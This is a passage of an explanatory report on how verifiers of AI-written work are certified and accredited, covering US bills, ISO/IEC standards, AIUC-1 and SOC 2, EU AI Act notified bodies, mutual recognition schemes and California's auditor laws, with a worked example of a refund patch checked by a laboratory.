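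Two older Senate bills differ on whether developers choose their verifier. The VET AI Act, which John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments, and an advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying assessors. Developers could still choose their own assessors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers of advanced systems take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. This would take the choice away from developers, but they would all have the same verifier, so a weakness in the department's tests would affect them all.

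Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the six companies meet their deadline, they will by then have chosen their first auditors under the accord without any legal definition of independence.

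## Who certifies verifiers, and who accepts the certificates?

Shop C can't easily judge whether laboratory B is good at testing payment software, but it can ask whether somebody competent has already examined B. Accreditation bodies examine laboratories and certifiers in this way. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A certifier might certify company A, while an accreditation body accredits B or the certifier.

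### Who checks whom

| Link | Who checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The refund patch | Laboratory B | B withdraws its verdict |
| Laboratory B | A national accreditation body | B loses its accreditation, and C must decide which of B's old verdicts to keep |
| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | It loses international recognition, and so do the laboratories it accredited |
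| The international arrangement | Nobody above it | Governments and companies stop accepting its members' word |

Accreditation bodies have no superior, so they examine one another. In Europe they do this through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation, as the German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* explains. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which EU law forbids from making a profit or selling the services it accredits others to provide. This removes some of the temptations that a laboratory faces.

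A failure high in the chain of certification also affects those below it. A laboratory can lose its recognition abroad because of its accreditor's mistakes, much as genuine websites lost their certificates when browsers rejected DigiNotar. This doesn't make the laboratory's past verdicts wrong, but it gives C one less reason to believe them.

A laboratory's failures can go unnoticed for a long time because its accreditation body sees very little of its work. Suppose B issues 4,000 verdicts a year, 1% of them wrong, and the assessors pick 20 at random. They have an 18% chance of picking at least one wrong verdict, and they would still have to recognise it as wrong. Accreditation is better at detecting missing procedures and unqualified staff than at measuring how often a laboratory is right.

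### The impartiality rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standards that accreditation bodies apply. Three of them matter most here.

| Standard | What the body assesses | Main rules on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 (2012) | Individual items, by inspection | Three types of body, with different degrees of separation from the item's maker |
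| ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) | An organisation's management system | No consultancy on management systems; no certification within two years of carrying out the client's internal audits; auditors don't take the final decision |
| ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) | Products, processes and services | The certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain what it certifies; people who took no part in the evaluation take the decision |

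B's check of a single patch is closest to inspection. Under ISO/IEC 17020, a *type A* body is independent of everyone involved with the item and has no part in its design, manufacture, supply, use or maintenance. A *type B* body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that makes or uses such items, and inspects only for that organisation. A's own testing department could qualify as type B if A separated it clearly from development. A *type C* body may also belong to an organisation that makes the items, but it can inspect for outsiders too. It must ensure that no one both makes and inspects the same item.

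C should therefore ask for the type of inspection body as well as the accreditation. All three types can hold a valid accreditation, but only type A has the organisational independence that C probably expects.

The ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021-1 would also address one of Desai's worries about the White House accord, that a developer might hire a firm that helped design its controls. The accord's signatories could adopt this rule without waiting for Congress.

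ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats a certifier's income from its clients as a potential threat to impartiality, but still lets clients choose and pay their certifiers. Its examples of threats include self-interest, review of one's own work, familiarity and intimidation. Using the same language model as a client doesn't clearly fall under any of these. B could run its reviewer on the model that wrote the refund patch and still qualify as a type A body.

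### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. To meet it, A would have to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep records. A certificate would give C some assurance that A has a process for deciding who reviews its agent's work. It would not show that the agent's patches are correct, or even that the agent generally performs well.

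An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in the second and third years, according to the certifier Lazarus Alliance. Any firm can offer these certificates, so it matters whether the certifier is accredited. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, has accredited Bureau Veritas, a large inspection and certification company. According to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, this accreditation confirms the certifier's competence, impartiality and processes for this standard.

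A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers and was released in July 2025 (iTeh, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example on what auditors need to know. Written standards therefore cover each step behind a 42001 certificate, with one for A's management of AI, two for the certifier and another for the accreditation body.

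### AIUC-1 certifies an agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying the author of the work, because it applies to individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

Schellman (2026), an audit firm, says that the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, adds that the auditor examines the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

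AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. It then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed, and announced its full accreditation in November. It described itself as one of only a few firms with this status.

One company, AIUC, maintains the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. In the ISO system, different organisations do these jobs, and an accreditation body that performs badly can lose its recognition, whereas AIUC has no body above it that could withdraw recognition.

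Two factors work in the other direction. According to Sensiba's earlier announcement, AIUC is backed by a consortium of more than 250 security leaders at large companies, and companies like theirs are likely to rely on the certificates. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. If it bears part of the losses, certifying a bad agent will cost it money, which gives it a reason to be careful that an ordinary certifier lacks. However, every extra certificate is also a potential insurance sale, so this incentive works only if claims are frequent and large enough to outweigh the extra business.

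AIUC-1's main advantage is that AIUC updates it every quarter, while the international standards system takes years to revise its texts. For a new kind of product, a well-run private scheme with one organisation in charge may be better than a slower scheme that divides powers more cleanly. But C should not assume that "accredited auditor" means the same thing in both systems.

### The pairing with SOC 2

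In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint offering with AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company with AIUC-1 certification of its agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

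| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | One agent or agent system | An organisation's controls over a service |
| Who issues the result | A certification body | AIUC | An accounting firm, as a report and not a certificate |
| Who checks the examiner | An accreditation body | AIUC | Other accounting firms, through peer review |
| Does it test each output? | No | No | No |

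The two parts complement each other, because adversarial prompts can reveal that an agent leaks customer data but not that A's staff share the agent's passwords. Neither part would show whether the refund patch pays out €40 for two genuine requests of €20. The nearest SOC 2 category is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It's optional, and many companies report only on security.

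C also needs to read the report closely. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns about auditors who mostly ask staff whether a control works, without inspecting any evidence, and about tests that rely on a single example. One security alert proves that the alert system exists, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts over the rest of the year. KPMG adds that an auditor's business ties with the seller of compliance software can threaten its independence. The allegations against Delve centre on this kind of arrangement.

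The accounting profession is responding. KPMG notes that the AICPA has given peer reviewers new guidance on the risks in SOC 2 audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must obtain a certificate from a verifier called a *notified body* before it can sell some high-risk AI systems in the EU. A national authority designates each body and notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

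Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have tested each other's models, could therefore not act as notified bodies for each other's systems. A notified body's managers and assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement.

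The ban on use has an exception that lets a notified body use a high-risk system it has assessed if it needs the system for its own operations. This is sensible for, say, a building's access system. But the article doesn't require a body to find out whether an AI tool in its review process relies on the same model as the product under review.

Many high-risk systems never reach a notified body. Article 43 sets out who does the assessment.

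| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system where those standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body |
| Most other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider itself |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever that product's own law requires, often a notified body |

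*Harmonised standards* are European standards that count as evidence of compliance with the Act. The European standards organisations have missed two deadlines for them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the organisations had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Unless the relevant standards arrive in time, or the Commission issues a substitute, makers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

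The provider is also the first to decide which category its system belongs to. *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* points out that this gives companies a reason to understate the risk, since the authorities step in only later. An ordinary coding agent such as A's is not on the high-risk list, and the Act regulates AI systems, not each piece of code they write. None of these routes would give C a certificate for the refund patch.

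The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the obligations to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards were missing.

The delay also gives many countries time they need to designate notified bodies. A country can't designate one until it has an authority to do so. Member states had until August 2025 to set up both that authority and a market regulator, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had set up both and six had set up neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). The European Commission's *Article 35* (2026) requires the Commission to keep a public list of the designated bodies, so companies can see how many there are before the rules apply.

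Medical device certification has a shortage of certifiers. About 51 notified bodies have more than 15,000 applications waiting, and 71% of the bodies report that a certificate under the main device law takes more than 13 months. These figures come from *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells a product to address the shortage, but it attributes the 71% to a European Commission survey.

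The Act also covers cases where the authority withdraws a notified body's designation. Certificates that the body properly issued can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects companies that did nothing wrong, but a relying party may depend for some months on a certificate whose issuer can no longer issue them.

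### Accepting certificates from abroad

Without mutual recognition, B would need a separate accreditation in every country where shops use A's library. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to manage recognition for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) managed it for certifiers. They merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), which began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026).

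The merger took more than six years. ILAC and IAF decided to merge in October 2019 and legally founded the new organisation in October 2024. It admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. *Global Accreditation Cooperation* (2026), from the American accreditation body ANAB, describes the new organisation as solely responsible for recognition arrangements in all areas of testing, inspection and certification.

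UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) summarises the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The arrangement commits the accreditation bodies to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, but C or a government can still refuse B's report. Recognition applies only to the activities for which other members have examined the accreditation body, so C should check that these include the standard B works under.

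A government can require more than accreditation, as the EU does in the AI Act. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the requirements of Article 31 or equivalent ones. Without such an agreement, even an accredited American certifier can't certify a system under the Act.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates a product, a national certification body reviews the evaluation, and about thirty countries accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

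The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which requires basic testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Since 2014, members have generally had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, down from EAL4. Recognition can extend to higher levels if the certificate follows a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements that the members have endorsed for one type of product. European countries also recognise higher levels among themselves.

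Governments are least obliged to accept the most thorough evaluations. This makes some sense because a foreign government can compare basic tests fairly easily, but a deep evaluation depends on the judgement of particular experts. The protection profiles reduce this problem by specifying exactly what the laboratory must do. Buyers of AI verification may face the same trade-off, because a check that everyone accepts may be fairly shallow.

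The Common Criteria also come closer than the AI schemes to certifying an output, because each certificate applies to an exact version of a product. The certification body can extend the certificate to a new version after a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation. This works for a firewall with two releases a year, but it would not work for a library that A's agent patches several times a day.

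### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

Suppose A switches its agent to a new model the day after a quarterly AIUC-1 test. At ten patches a day, the agent can write about 900 patches before the next test. If A makes the switch at a random time, the agent can write about 450 on average. Annual audits under ISO/IEC 42001 leave a longer gap, and they would probably check whether A followed its procedure for changing models, not whether the new model works.

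The AI Act allows certificates to last up to four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This exception spares providers a new assessment each time a system changes as planned by learning from use, but it also makes the certificate depend on how well the provider predicted the system's behaviour.

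The number of cases in a quarterly test limits what it can show. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, one of its AI products, after more than 900 technical tests. Even if a product fails none of 900 tests, its true failure rate on similar inputs could be as high as 0.33%, or 33 failures in 10,000 uses, at 95% confidence. Adversarial tests are harder than most everyday use, so the failure rate in everyday use may be far lower, but these tests can also miss ordinary faults that no attacker would look for.

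A certificate's scope also matters. KPMG's covers only aIQ Capture, not its other AI tools. Similarly, A could get a customer-service agent certified and display the certificate on a website that sells the payment library. C can guard against this by looking up what the certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that runs a public register of security assessments, is working with AIUC to list AIUC-1 certificates there.

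### Fifty-one certifiers and one AI tool

There can be fewer separate opinions than certifiers if several certifiers rely on the same software. Conformo's platform checks a manufacturer's technical file against the medical-device rules and drafts the assessment report. The company reports that this cut the time per assessment by 21.2%. Qualified assessors review every finding, and the notified body still makes the decision.

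This is useful in a system with a long queue, and human review should remove many false alarms. It helps less with faults the tool misses, because these never appear among the findings. If many of the 51 notified bodies adopted the same tool, they could overlook the same gaps even though they remained independent organisations.

Conformo also offers manufacturers a free program to check their files before they apply. It is unclear from the release how much this program has in common with the notified bodies' tool. If they share a model, manufacturers may already have fixed most of the problems the notified bodies' tool can detect, as when Copilot's reviewer checks code already revised in response to its own comments. A notified body that uses such a tool should have its assessors read part of each file without it.

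### Does anyone certify AI verifiers?

Fieldguide (2026) comes close to being an example of a certified AI verifier. The company makes AI agents that help accountants with audits, and in May it announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1 certification. The certification tests measure how well the agents withstand attacks and stay within their limits, but not how often they overlook a false document in an audit file or whether they make the same mistakes as the AI system that prepared the file.

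California has gone furthest in regulating the people and firms that verify AI. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they are intended to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. The table is based on the text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the account of AB 1405 in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

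| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A compulsory register of AI auditors | A voluntary status, "independent verification organization" |
| Timing | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Criteria due by May 2027, under a later executive order |
| Conflicts of interest | Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or use staff who were responsible for the subject at the client in the past 12 months | The client may pay market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result |
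| Control | No interest that would be likely to impair objectivity | No operational or management dependence on the client |

Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't decide the case. Both laws cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they apparently wouldn't cover B's test of a refund patch.

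BSA, a software industry association, argued that a state framework for verifiers was premature, even after amendments removed a proposed standards commission from the bill. That concern is strongest where the state would have to endorse particular methods of testing AI, since those are still changing quickly. It is weaker for rules that bar verifiers from reviewing their own work or accepting a fee that depends on a pass, because other professions settled such rules long ago.

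The executive order also asked for advice on placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies. Verifiers there would see much more, but, like IEEE's "integrated" teams, they might adopt the developers' view of the problem.

None of these schemes calls for measuring whether a verifier's errors are independent of those of the AI it checks. SB 813 would allow this, because applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. California's agency could ask applicants to include the coincident-failure ratios between their AI reviewers and the main models that companies use.

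Laboratory accreditation already has a suitable procedure, the *proficiency test*, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires accredited laboratories to compare their performance with that of others where appropriate comparisons exist. For software, the samples could be patches with known flaws, some written by widely used AI agents and some altered by people.

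With 20 laboratories and ten authoring models, the organiser might collect 100 natural errors from each model and add 100 planted ones. Each laboratory would review 1,100 flawed patches, making 22,000 reviews in total, plus some correct patches to measure false alarms. Fully automated reviews at €1 each would cost €22,000. If engineers spent two hours on each patch, the reviews would take 44,000 hours. The organiser could therefore test automated verifiers on the full set but would have to test people on a small sample, which would make their results less certain.

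Unlike today's certificates, one from such a scheme would have to list results for each pairing of author and verifier, with the versions of both models, and each result would lapse when either model changed. C could then look up how B's reviewer had performed on errors made by the model behind A's agent.
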